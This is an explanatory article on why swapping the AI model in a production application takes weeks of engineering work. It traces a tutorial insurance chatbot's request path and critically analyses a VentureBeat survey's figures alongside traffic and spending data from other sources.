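# How much work it takes to replace the AI model in a working application: the VentureBeat survey of October 2026

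## What does it mean to swap the model in a production system?

A model swap replaces the AI model inside a working application and leaves the rest of the application unchanged. The models here are large language models, programs that take in text and generate text in response. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train them and sell access over the internet. A business can build its own software around one of these models, such as a chat assistant for its customers, and pay the provider for each request. That software becomes a production system, rather than a trial or prototype, once customers or employees depend on it.

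Providers release new models every few months, so the owner of a production system must repeatedly decide whether to switch. In October 2026 the technology news outlet VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 70% of respondents whose companies had swapped a model put the extra engineering work at a few weeks or more. Following a single request through an application helps explain why the work can take that long even though the swap itself can be a one-line edit.

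### The path of one request

Anthropic's *Customer support agent* is a tutorial for building Eva, a chatbot for a fictional car insurer called Acme Insurance. Eva is far simpler than any chatbot a real insurer would run, but it has most of the same parts.

Suppose a customer types that they would like a quote for their electric car. The harness, which is the code around the model that feeds it instructions and controls which tools it can call, first assembles a prompt, the instructions and material that an application sends to a model. Eva's prompt briefly states who Eva is, describes the company and its policies, and gives five sample exchanges that show good answers and five rules, including one against mentioning a competitor's products. The harness also adds the whole conversation so far, including the customer's new message, because Anthropic's service keeps no memory between requests,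 according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). All of this text costs money with each request because providers bill by the token, the unit of text (often part of a word) in which models read and write.

In many companies, the request then goes through a gateway, which is software that passes all requests from the company's applications to the model providers. The gateway may include a router, which sends each request to a chosen model. Eva has neither and sends its requests straight to Anthropic.

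The model now generates a response. It can answer a question about opening hours directly, because the hours are in the prompt. But a price depends on the car and the driver, so the application has to calculate it. The engineers therefore give the model a tool, which is a function of the application that the model can request. Eva's tool, `get_quote`, takes the car's make, model, year and mileage and the driver's age, and returns a monthly premium. When the conversation contains all five values, the model outputs a tool call, a structured message that names the tool and fills in the values.

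The model does not run the tool. OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for OpenAI's models, lays out the exchange in five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code.
4. The application sends a second request that includes the result.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls.

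So a single customer question can require two or more requests to the model. OpenAI's other examples of tools include looking up a customer's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. A wrong call to one of these tools does more damage than a clumsy sentence in a reply.

Before the customer sees a reply, the harness checks what came back. Eva's checks are minimal: the code stops with an error if the model calls a tool that does not exist or if the response contains no text. If all is well, the quote appears in the chat window. (In the tutorial it is always $100 a month, because the pricing function is a placeholder.)

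Engineers also test the whole application before they release it. They use an evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases that they can rerun after every change to see whether the application still works. Anthropic suggests that a chatbot like Eva should interpret at least 95% of inquiries correctly, keep 95% of its responses on the subject of car insurance, and get 100% of quotes right.

### The parts that engineers write for one model

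The pricing function, the chat window and the facts about what a policy covers would work equally well with any model. But Marshall points out that a production application can also rely on prompts, tools and tests that engineers tailored to one model, and the request above passes through all of them.

Engineers develop the prompt by running the application, seeing what goes wrong and adding a line to correct it, so over time the prompt fills up with corrections for one model's habits. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* provides corrections of this kind for OpenAI's own models. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than its predecessors to stop and ask for clarification, and that it tends to format its answers as lists and tables. The guide includes ready-made paragraphs that tell the model to infer what the user wants and finish the job, or to write in plain prose. A model that already proceeded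 without asking would not need the first instruction, and might go too far if given it. OpenAI advises developers to test the paragraphs with whichever model they choose.

Tool definitions look more mechanical, but they contain English descriptions that the model has to interpret, and wording that helps one model can hinder another. OpenAI recommends adding examples to cure recurring failures, then warns that examples may make reasoning models worse. (Reasoning models are those that generate a stretch of working before they answer.)

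The harness is the least obvious case, since it is ordinary code. Anthropic holds that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", Claude being its family of models. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran as an agent, working through a long task by calling tools repeatedly, it tended to stop too early as the conversation neared the maximum length the model can take in. Anthropic's engineers added code that cleared the conversation at intervals. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early, and the code was unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes from this case that engineers need to question such assumptions often.

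Even Eva has an assumption of this sort. The tutorial's code checks only the last item of the model's response for a tool call, and runs only that one. This works as long as the model makes one call at a time, but OpenAI tells developers to assume that a response may contain several.

Tests can also be skewed towards the old model. If engineers add a test case whenever the application makes a mistake in use, the evaluation set covers the old model's mistakes thoroughly but few of a new model's. Some companies also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Marshall notes that this work does not automatically carry over to a replacement.

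### Why a swap looks like a one-line change

None of this tailoring is visible where an engineer swaps the model. Eva's code sets the model in a single line, `MODEL = "claude-opus-5-5"`, and an engineer can switch to another Claude model by changing only the name in quotation marks.

Gateways extend the same convenience to models from different companies. Each provider has its own format for requests, and a gateway can accept one format for all of them. Cloudflare's *Unified API (OpenAI compat)*, the documentation for one such gateway, shows the same short program several times with only the model name changed, for example from `openai/gpt-5.2` to `anthropic/claude-4-5-sonnet` or `google/gemini-2.5-pro`. A company can get much the same effect without a gateway. Google accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and Google's *OpenAI compatibility* says developers who already use OpenAI's software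 library need to change three lines: the access key, the address that receives requests, and the name of the model.

This understandably led people to expect that swapping models would be easy. *Stop chasing new models*, a Mozilla.ai blog post promoting a gateway called Otari, says, "A new model should be a configuration change, not an application rewrite." In May 2026, VentureBeat called a model "relatively easy to swap, at least in theory". It was comparing the model with the environment in which a company's agents run. Once a company keeps its agents' workflows, permissions, credentials, logs and memory with one provider, leaving that provider is more like changing infrastructure. That comparison may well be right, but the qualification "at least in theory" turned out to matter. Five months later, VentureBeat's survey asked what had happened in practice.

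The common format standardises the shape of requests and responses. It does not standardise what the model does in between, and even the same setting can mean different things on different models. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers. On Google's compatible service, the value "minimal" becomes "low" on Gemini 3.1 Pro, stays "minimal" on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and becomes a budget of 1,024 tokens on Gemini 2.5. Applications cannot switch reasoning off on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the Gemini 3 models.

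The shared format can also become outdated. Cloudflare's gateway and Google's service both imitate an OpenAI format called Chat Completions. OpenAI has since introduced the Responses format, and two of its recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, accept tool calls only in that format. An application like Eva that sends Chat Completions requests directly to OpenAI could not switch to GPT-6 Astra just by changing the model name. Eva's code attaches its list of tools to every request, so engineers would first have to rewrite the code that sends requests and reads responses.

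### Routing, upgrading and changing provider

People use "switching models" for three different things, and the amount of work involved depends on which one they mean.

Routing means choosing a model for each request from several that a company keeps in use. Marshall reports that Adobe's marketing agent uses a cheaper model to select the relevant background material and then sends the prompt to a larger one. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, uses smaller models for repeated, well-defined jobs, such as matching freelancers to clients, and larger ones for open-ended work. With Cloudflare's gateway, an engineer can write `dynamic/customer-support` in place of a model's name, and the gateway then selects the model using a route that the company has set up. The practice is common. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a report by the technology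 company F5, in which organisations relied on seven AI models on average and 52% chained or orchestrated several. Those figures do not show how many organisations had ever replaced a model in a running application.

Routing works best when each model has its own type of task. Switching models in the middle of a conversation costs more, because providers charge much less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, and a second model can't use the first one's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation again. With Claude Opus 5.5, a million input tokens cost $4 when new and $0.20 when cached, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic advises against switching within a session for this reason. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform infrastructure engineering at Upwork, said at a VentureBeat event that he would happily let a small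 model finish a coding challenge that a large one had started, but that in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

Upgrading means replacing a model with another from the same provider, typically its successor. This ought to be the easy case, and the migration guide does describe the move from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 as "mostly drop-in". The name changes by one digit. The guide then lists four changes that can break an application's code:

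- The service now rejects some requests from applications that edit the instructions, the tools or earlier messages in the middle of a conversation.
- The old model cannot read the stored reasoning of the new one, which matters to a company that falls back to the old model partway through a conversation.
- On nearly every platform, an earlier version of the tool for operating a computer returns an error.
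- An application that pairs the model with a second, advisory model has to upgrade the adviser as well.

Other differences produce no error. Suppose Acme's engineers changed Eva's one line from Claude Opus 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. The tutorial's code never sets a reasoning effort, so Eva would go from the old model's default, medium, to the new one's, high. Anthropic warns that the request succeeds and the change shows up only in cost, speed and results. The price per token would also double. Eva's code caps each response at 2,048 tokens, including the model's reasoning, so on a hard question the reasoning could in principle use up the allowance before any text reached the customer. Anthropic's checklist therefore tells developers not only to change the model's name but also to rerun their own evaluations, measure cost and speed again, and review the prompts they carry over. OpenAI's guide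 to GPT-6 similarly tells them to set the name, then check the reasoning effort, the tool calls, the settings that the new models no longer accept, and the prompts.

Changing provider means replacing, for example, a Claude model with a Gemini or GPT model. The company needs a new access key and address, unless a gateway supplies them, and must follow different rules about what a request may contain. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the application tries to force a tool call. An insurer whose harness forces a call to `get_quote` at a certain point in the conversation would have to redesign that step before switching to that model. Engineers coming from a competitor's model would also lack a migration guide written for their exact starting point, because Anthropic's guide covers moves from earlier Claude models.

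VentureBeat asked survey respondents whether, in the past 12 months, their company had put a different model into a production AI system and kept the application around it. The question covered both upgrades, such as from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2, and changes of provider, such as from OpenAI to Google, without distinguishing between them. Routing alone does not fit the description, and Marshall treats it as a different job, but a respondent whose company had changed the model behind one of its routes could reasonably have answered yes.

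## What did the survey find, and how reliable are its figures?

VentureBeat asked about model swaps in its survey on agentic orchestration, which means coordinating AI agents by deciding which one runs when and what each may do. The survey is part of VB Pulse, VentureBeat's programme of monthly surveys. Respondents looked back over 12 months, so their answers cover swaps between roughly October 2025 and October 2026. Marshall notes that the survey closed before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the results include no swaps to that model.

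### What respondents answered

In the survey, 47% of respondents said their company had swapped a model. Every other result covers only this group. Multiplying a result by 0.47 gives its share of all respondents, so the 70% of this group who reported a few weeks or more of extra work make up about 33% of the whole sample.

| Answer | Share of swappers | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| A few weeks or more of engineering work beyond changing the model | 70% | 33% |
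| More than a month (also counted in the row above) | 36% | 17% |
| Almost no effort, close to a configuration change | 13% | 6% |
| Effort not described | 17% | 8% |
| New model performed as well as the old one or better | 55% | 26% |
| Performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or the company went back to the original model | 45% | 21% |

According to Marshall's headline, a swap takes weeks "for most companies". That is true of the companies that had made a swap, 70% of which reported that it took weeks. Among all respondents the figure was 33%, mainly because about half had no swap to report. The 70% figure is more useful to a company planning to replace a model, while the 33% figure is better for judging how widespread the experience is.

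The other 53% may include companies that would have found a swap hard. Some may have had no reason to change models, and others may have kept theirs because they expected weeks of work. A company could also truthfully have answered no if it tested a new model, disliked the results and never released it, or if it changed models before launch. PayPal moved its shopping agent to a smaller model and fine-tuned it during internal research and testing, before the agent reached any customers. The survey therefore leaves out some of the work of changing models, possibly including the hardest cases, where the company gave up early.

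Marshall writes that 70% of respondents whose companies swapped a model said the swap took a few weeks or more, and that "of those same respondents" 36% said it took more than a month. The quoted phrase most naturally refers to all respondents whose companies swapped a model, and the table follows that reading. On that reading, 34% of this group reported between a few weeks and a month, and 36% reported more than a month. If Marshall instead meant 36% of those who reported a few weeks or more, swaps of over a month would come to 25% of the group and 12% of all respondents.

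Marshall's summary of the results does not describe the 17% of swappers who reported neither "a few weeks or more" nor "almost no effort". Their swaps probably took some days, or a week or two, but some of them may not have known how long the swap took. This makes a modest difference to the share reporting a few weeks or more. If all 17% had answered "don't know", that share would be 70 out of 83, or 84%, of the people who did know. If all of them had reported a shorter swap, it would stay at 70%.

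Among swappers, 55% reported that the new model at least matched its predecessor. The remaining 45% gave one of two answers: performance fell and the company reworked the application to suit the new model, or the company returned to the original one. Marshall gives only the combined figure for these two answers, so the share of swaps that companies reversed could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 45%.

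The reported answers also do not clearly cover a company that accepted a small drop in quality because the new model was much cheaper or faster. Its respondent would have had to round the result up to "as well" or choose an answer that did not apply. And the answers do not specify when to judge performance. Suppose a new model did badly in its first week, engineers spent a month on the prompts, and the application then worked better than ever. One respondent could correctly report that performance dropped and the company reworked the application, and another that the new model did better. So at least some of the 55% may be describing performance after rework rather than a model that worked well from the start.

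### What the answers cannot explain

VentureBeat did not ask why companies replaced their models, whether the new model was cheaper, which parts of the application they reworked, or whether they used a gateway. The question also did not distinguish upgrades from changes of provider.

These omissions limit what anyone can conclude about causes. The 13% whose swap was close to a configuration change might all have had gateways, or none of them might, so the 70% doesn't show that gateways fail to deliver the easy swaps their makers promise. The results are also consistent with upgrades being easy and changes of provider being hard, but they don't confirm it. Marshall offers explanations for why swaps are difficult, but they come from interviews and event sessions with leaders at companies such as Uber, PayPal and Box, not from the survey's respondents.

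The article also does not show whether the swaps that took weeks were the ones that went badly, because it gives the totals for effort and outcome separately. The totals fit more than one explanation, including the natural one that the new model performed worse and engineers spent weeks fixing the problems.

Among swappers, 70% had a long swap and 45% had a bad outcome (rework or a return to the old model). These shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of swappers had both. At most 45% had both, which would be the case if every bad outcome came with a long swap. Therefore at least 25% of swappers (70% minus 45%) had a long swap with a good outcome, meaning they reported weeks of extra work although the new model did as well as the old one or better.

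This minimum means that failed swaps cannot account for all the long ones. In at least 36% of the long swaps (25 out of 70), the company spent weeks and had a good outcome. These companies may have used the time to check that the new model was safe to release, or they may have had to adapt the application before it performed as well. We can't tell without knowing which parts they worked on.

The lower limit of 15% is probably too low, because it would require every one of the shorter swaps to have gone badly, including those that took almost no effort. A company that had reworked its application is unlikely to have described the swap as almost no effort. Another might have changed one line, seen the results get worse and changed the line back, which would count as a bad outcome with almost no work. If all the nearly effortless swaps went well, the overlap would be at least 28% of swappers.

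### How far chance could move the figures

Any survey of a sample has some random error, and the smaller the sample, the larger the likely error. No sample size for October was available for the calculations here, so earlier waves (monthly rounds) of the survey serve as a guide. The August wave drew 221 responses, 169 of them from people who qualified by working at an organisation with 100 or more employees, according to Marshall (2026) in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. The June wave had 101 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, and another wave, apparently July's, had 107, according to Plumb (2026) in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*.

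If the share of respondents who had swapped models in October matched August's 47%, about 80 of the 169 were swappers, and the 70% figure represents about 56 of them. The uncertainty in such a figure is usually given as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true share in about 95% of random samples. In the simplest version, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 80), or about 5.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 10 points either way, so the interval runs from 60% to 80%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 59% to 79%.

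The table gives Wilson confidence intervals for each main result, first for a wave as large as August's and then for a wave of 107 people, about 50 of whom would be swappers. These are estimates of what the October intervals might be, and they are valid only if the sample was random.

| Result | Reported share | Interval with 169 respondents | Interval with 107 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company swapped a model | 47% | 40% to 55% | 38% to 56% |
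| A few weeks or more of extra work | 70% | 59% to 79% | 56% to 81% |
| More than a month | 36% | 26% to 47% | 24% to 50% |
| Almost no effort | 13% | 7% to 22% | 6% to 25% |
| Reworked or went back | 45% | 35% to 56% | 32% to 59% |

The claim that most swaps took weeks is well supported. Even with the smaller sample, the lower end of its interval is 56%. That would fall to 50% only if the survey had about 24 respondents who had swapped models, or about 51 respondents in total, roughly half the size of the June wave. It also seems safe to say that nearly effortless swaps were a minority, since the upper end of their interval is at most 25%.

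The survey does not establish, however, whether good outcomes are more common than bad ones. The interval around the 45% runs from 35% to 56%, which includes 50%, so luck could easily have turned a small majority of bad outcomes into a small majority of good ones. To show with the same confidence that good outcomes were more common, VentureBeat would have needed about 384 swappers, or more than 800 respondents. The results support Marshall's description of swaps as mixed, but not a claim that most swaps succeed.

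Marshall reports that the 45% share "has not changed in a statistically significant way" since September. This is weak evidence that the share stayed the same, because with about 80 swappers in each wave, the September figure would have had to differ by around 15 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. A September figure of 32% or 58% would have counted as no significant change. VB Pulse's September survey on AI infrastructure, which had 102 respondents, illustrates how large a change may need to be. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) identifies only one statistically significant change from August, a rise from 11% to 23% in the share who named the cost of tokens as a factor in choosing infrastructure.

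There is also little reason to expect a real change between September and October. If both waves asked about the previous 12 months, eleven of those months were the same, so a sudden improvement in October, such as better migration tools from a provider, would have affected only a small part of the period respondents described. The comparison is mainly useful as a check on the sample. The two waves' answers were not wildly different, which is some evidence that October's 45% was not a fluke.

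### Who the respondents were

All of these intervals assume a random sample of companies with at least 100 employees, but VentureBeat did not choose its respondents at random. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes the respondents to two waves of another VB Pulse survey as separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to answer. VentureBeat also describes the respondents to its August orchestration wave as self-selected. It advises that some findings from its five VB Pulse surveys of June "should be read directionally", meaning that the direction of a result is more reliable than its exact size.

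A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. VentureBeat's respondents have clearly differed from one wave to the next. The survey asks which platform a company mainly uses to coordinate its agents, and the most common answer was Microsoft in the April–May wave, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Marshall attributes these shifts to changes in the sample and calls the August figures for individual vendors "a snapshot, not a trend".

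The size of the swings is more striking than the order. The table compares the wave of 107 respondents with the August wave on questions asked in both. The August shares for the three products are calculated from counts out of 168 respondents.

| Answer | Apparently July (107 respondents) | August (169 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses Microsoft AI Foundry or Copilot Studio | 70% | 18% |
| Uses OpenAI's agent tools | 68% | 45% |
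| Uses Anthropic's Claude Platform | 47% | 27% |
| Expects a hybrid of provider and outside tools to control its agents by the end of 2026 | 53% | 33% |
| Expects a model provider's service to do so | 14% | 26% |

Companies do not abandon Microsoft's products that quickly in a month, so the two groups of respondents must have been quite different, unless VentureBeat changed the way it asked. Small differences in how the two articles describe the options don't seem to explain the change. In August, the OpenAI option covered either of two products, while the earlier article mentions only one, yet its share fell.

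Something similar happened in the survey that Plumb covers. The share of respondents who let AI agents change production systems without human review, or were working towards it, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. (The figures leave out companies that don't use such agents.) The share of respondents with the final say on AI purchases rose from 44% to 53% over the same period, so Plumb checked whether this explained the fall. Among final decision-makers alone, the fall was even steeper, from 88% to 61%. Plumb takes this as a sign of a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations. But the two waves surveyed separate groups, and the check rules out only the difference in purchasing authority as the explanation. The groups could also have differed in industry, company size or enthusiasm for agents.

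Another month's respondents could therefore have given noticeably different figures, and the intervals in the earlier table are too narrow as a guide to companies in general. None of this shows that the October figures are wrong. But among all companies with at least 100 employees, the share that had swapped a model is probably lower than 47%, because people who follow AI news closely and answer surveys about AI agents probably work at companies that are keener than average to try new models.

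It is harder to guess which way the sample might skew the 70% figure. Someone who has just spent six weeks on a difficult swap has more reason to respond than someone who changed one line. But this was a general survey about coordinating agents, with many questions on other subjects, so few people would have joined it to complain about a swap. Keen companies may also be better prepared than most, which would make their swaps quicker than average. The August wave leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. If October's did too, that could raise or lower the figure, because such companies may have fewer engineers to spare but may also have simpler applications.

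The bias would have to be fairly strong to overturn the main finding. If only half of swaps really took weeks, people with these long swaps would have to be 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to take part as people with short ones to produce the survey's figure of 70% among swappers. That is possible, but it is a large difference for a survey on a broader subject. If they were 1.5 times as likely, the true share would be about 61%, still a clear majority.

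VentureBeat also treats each respondent as a company. The description of Marshall's article on the October survey refers to "organizations" that swapped a model, and Marshall's article on the August wave describes a count of people as "53 of the 162 enterprises". If two colleagues answered, their company would count twice. A company with 100 employees and one chatbot counts the same as a bank with 50,000 employees and dozens of AI systems, so the results don't measure the share of all model swaps, or of all AI systems, that ran into trouble.

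Some respondents may have been consultants rather than employees. The September infrastructure survey included consultants who serve companies of the required size. Marshall describes October's respondents as people who work on AI "for" companies with at least 100 employees, which could include consultants, although the article does not mention any. A consultant with several clients would have had to decide which company the question was about.

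### What "a few weeks" measures

Even a perfect sample of companies would leave some doubt about the answers, because respondents had to recall the past year and many may not have done the work they were describing. In the August wave, 83 of the 169 respondents made final decisions on AI purchases and another 55 recommended or influenced them. Plumb lists the jobs of VB Pulse's respondents as software and machine-learning engineers, product and programme managers, and vice presidents and directors of data, AI and analytics. A vice president may remember mainly that a swap finished late, while an engineer who did the work will have a better idea of how long it took but may know nothing of swaps elsewhere in the company. Respondents can also misremember dates, and so report a painful swap from 14 months ago as if it fell within the 12-month window.

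Many companies will have made more than one swap. Ren Zhang, PayPal's vice president in charge of AI products, said the company had had to change the model in an application "many times". Developers can switch even faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) puts the half-life of an AI model at six weeks, based on usage data from Vercel, a platform for building and hosting web applications. But the survey results give only one answer on effort per respondent, so someone whose company made five swaps might have described the latest, the most typical or the worst, or added them all together.

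It is safer to read the survey's 70% as the share of respondents who reported a swap that took a few weeks or more than as the chance that any given swap will take that long. The two figures could differ a lot if respondents reported the swap they remembered best, which was the worst. Suppose that one swap in three takes a few weeks or more, that each company makes three swaps a year, and that every respondent reports the worst one. The chance that all three swaps are short is (2/3)³, or about 30%, so about 70% of respondents would report a long swap even though two swaps in three are quick. This example is extreme, because it assumes that everyone reports the worst case and that one swap has no bearing on the next. In practice, a company whose first swap was hard probably finds the second one hard too, and some respondents will have described a typical swap.

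The applications varied as well. "A production AI system" could be a basic assistant like Eva or a set of agents that pass work to one another, and the two are unlikely to take the same effort to move to a new model. In the wave of 107, 82% of respondents said that some of their systems, but no more than half, were true multi-step agents. The October totals combine simple and complicated systems, so the 70% may not hold for either kind alone.

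It is also unclear whether the survey's figures measure labour or calendar time. "A few weeks" of engineering work sounds like labour, but Marshall also writes that the swap "took more than a month", which sounds like calendar time. One engineer who spends every Friday on a swap for six weeks does six days of work, while five engineers working on it full-time over the same period do 150. Both companies could report that their swap took more than a month. A swap that needs four days of an engineer's time can also take a month if it has to pass a security review or wait for the next scheduled release.

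It is also unclear where the extra work begins. Marshall describes it as engineering work "beyond changing the model itself", which would include rewriting prompts and repairing tools. It could also include testing, but respondents may have disagreed about whether to count that, so teams that did the same work could have given different answers. If two teams each spend two weeks testing every release, one might leave out those weeks because it always does that testing, while the other might count them because there would have been no release without the swap.

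## Do other data agree that replacing a model is slow?

On 12 November 2026, the day VentureBeat published its results, TechRadar ran Cawley's article on Vercel's six-week half-life, which seems to suggest that teams replace models quickly. According to its headline, most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old, and teams move to new models "almost as fast as labs release them". If most swaps take weeks, one might expect traffic to stay on old models for much longer.

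Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Vercel's gateway records which model handled each request, but not how long engineers spent on prompts and tests before sending it.

### What a six-week half-life implies

A model's half-life most naturally means the time it takes to lose half its traffic to newer models. Vercel measures volume on its gateway in tokens. If traffic falls at a steady rate as models age, a six-week half-life would put 1 − 0.5^(8.7/6), or about 63%, of tokens on models less than two months (8.7 weeks) old, which agrees with the "most" in the headline. Only about one token in 400 would go to a model more than a year old.

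Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers seven months of traffic up to April 2026 from more than 200,000 teams, shows fast turnover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken over most of the Claude Sonnet traffic by its first full month on the market, although the older versions remained available. Vercel concludes that "the migration is a config change". But the traffic can't establish that, because it would look the same if every team had spent three weeks rewriting prompts before changing the setting. Vercel also sells the gateway, so it benefits if switching looks easy.

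The six-week figure conflicts less with VentureBeat's 70% than it appears to. Only 36% of respondents who swapped models reported that it took more than a month, so up to 64% of the swaps may have taken a month or less. A company that started work on the day of a model's release and needed four weeks would have switched within six. Vercel's data are harder to reconcile with the 53% of respondents who reported no swap in 12 months, a period of more than eight six-week half-lives.

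### How most traffic can move while most applications stay put

Vercel's figures are shares of tokens, whereas VentureBeat counted respondents. Suppose 100 companies run one application each, and five of those applications account for 80% of all tokens. If only those five switch on the day a new model comes out, the new model will account for 80% of tokens even though 95 applications haven't switched.

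The same example can reproduce VentureBeat's results if 47 of the 100 companies swap models and 33 of those 47 (70%) need a few weeks or more. The five giants are among the 14 that swap quickly, and the other 95 companies split the remaining 20% of tokens equally.

| Group | Companies | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Giants, quick swap | 5 | 80% |
| Others, quick swap | 9 | 2% |
| Others, swap of a few weeks or more | 33 | 7% |
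| No swap | 53 | 11% |

Quick swaps now account for 82% of all tokens, but 70% of the companies that swapped models did so slowly, and more than half of all companies never swapped.

These numbers are invented, but traffic on Vercel's gateway is certainly uneven. Each team in the busiest group in Vercel's index makes at least 10 million requests a month, as many as 1,000 teams making 10,000 each. Teams in that group also use an average of 35 models regularly (at least 100 requests in the month), against three for teams making between 1,000 and 10,000 requests. A team with 35 models has presumably had to build good tools for changing them. The index does not give the number of teams in each group, so traffic could be more or less concentrated than in the example.

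The share of tokens that a group of models handles can differ widely from the share of customers who use them. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 29% of its gateway's tokens in June, but only about one enterprise customer in eight used one in production. The comparison is imperfect because the 29% includes customers of every kind, and Vercel defined open-weight models more narrowly for the token share than for the customer share. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by August the token share had reached 56%, yet these models took only 14% of estimated spending. Token counts give a lot of weight to cheap work done in bulk.

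That kind of work can move quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from under 1% of tokens in April to second place in July. Most of the token share that Google lost went to DeepSeek. The change was concentrated in consumer-facing applications such as personal assistants, where Google's share fell by more than half in one month. One DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway. This is good evidence that some live applications change provider within weeks. But these may be the easiest applications to change, because their mistakes do less harm than, for example, an insurer's wrong quotes. Vercel notes that a personal assistant's mistakes affect only one user, who quickly corrects them.

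Traffic can also shift to new models without anyone replacing an old one. New applications tend to start on new models, and the gateway's token volume rose 29% in June. Two months of growth at that rate would multiply traffic by 1.66 (1.29²), so 40% of the total would be added traffic. If all of that went to recent models, they would have a 40% share even if every existing application had kept its model.

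People who use coding tools often pick the model from a menu. When thousands of programmers select a new model, a lot of traffic moves, but no company has replaced the model in a production system. The tool's makers did much of the work earlier, when they built it to support many models. Vercel's *Leaderboards*, which covers applications that opted in, ranked two coding tools, Cline and Kilo Code, among the top four applications in one week. The other two were Poke, a text-message assistant, and Zo Computer, a personal cloud computer with AI.

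Some of the early traffic to a new model must also come from trials. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and within four days it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8. Few companies could have tested a replacement properly in that time. (Anthropic then suspended access until July to comply with a US export-control directive.) In the two weeks after the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, its number of customers grew much faster than its token usage, as you would expect if many teams were trying it on a small scale. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* measures adoption by the share of teams that used a model within 24 hours of its launch, so a team that sent Jev one test question would count as much as a team that moved its whole application.

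### Counting organisations instead of tokens

Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* found that organisations add new models quickly but are slow to retire old ones. Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' applications, including their requests to AI models, and the report draws on data from more than a thousand of its customers. It gives the share of organisations that use each model, so a small company counts as much as a large one.

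Datadog's and Vercel's figures can be compared fairly directly for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Vercel's gateway, it had most of the Sonnet traffic by its first full month. Among Datadog's customers, 17% of organisations used it in its first month, but 19% were still using its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, in March 2026. An organisation that had moved everything except one forgotten application would count towards both shares. Even so, many organisations were still using the old model for something when the new one already handled most of the Sonnet tokens on Vercel's gateway.

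Differences in counting can't explain everything, though. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was still the most common model in the requests that Datadog examined for March 2026. On the simple calculation above, a model nearly two years old should have almost no traffic left. Heavy users carry more weight in Datadog's figures because it counted requests rather than organisations. The most likely explanation, however, is that Datadog's customers run different applications from Vercel's, including more old systems that nobody has updated. Vercel's six-week figure is also more recent, and turnover may have sped up since March. Datadog warns that its sample leans towards companies that take software infrastructure seriously and use a lot of cloud services, so it doesn't represent companies in general either.

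*The AI Colander*, by the technology investor Tomasz Tunguz, also counts customers but finds much faster turnover. It puts the share of a model's customers still using it in the fifth month at between the high single digits and about 40%. With a six-week half-life, about 8% would remain after five months, near the bottom of that range. The models that keep the most customers, at 40%, would have a half-life of about 16 weeks. So counting tokens doesn't fully explain the rapid turnover. But the lost customers include both those who tried a model for a week and dropped it and those who built an application on it and later replaced the model, and only the latter made a swap.

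### What spending data can show

OpenRouter and Ramp, two other common sources of figures on which models businesses use, both measure spending. Marshall points out that neither source's figures can show whether a company is trying a platform or building on it.

OpenRouter passes developers' requests to whichever model they select and publishes weekly spending on each provider's models. In the week of 7 September 2026, spending on OpenAI's models exceeded spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024. OpenRouter's users are developers and end users, and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. Its figures leave out many large companies, which often buy access through negotiated contracts or through cloud services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

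Ramp calculates its AI Index from the company card and bill payments of tens of thousands of businesses that use its services. In August, 43.8% of US businesses in the index paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share grew slightly faster that month. The index excludes large companies that manage their spending through other services, free AI tools, and employees' personal accounts.

Neither source is much help with swaps. A company that upgraded from Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 would still be paying Anthropic, so Ramp's index would not change. A company that opened an OpenAI account to run a test would raise OpenAI's share without replacing anything. Ramp also publishes some figures for individual models, which are more useful here. In the August figures that International Business Times cites, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of business spending on Anthropic's models, about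 two months after its release. Most of the spending had not moved to the newest flagship, though some of the other 89% may have gone to models that were also fairly new.

### What other surveys asked

Several other surveys report how often companies change their AI systems or how many models they use, but only VentureBeat's reports how much engineering work a swap took.

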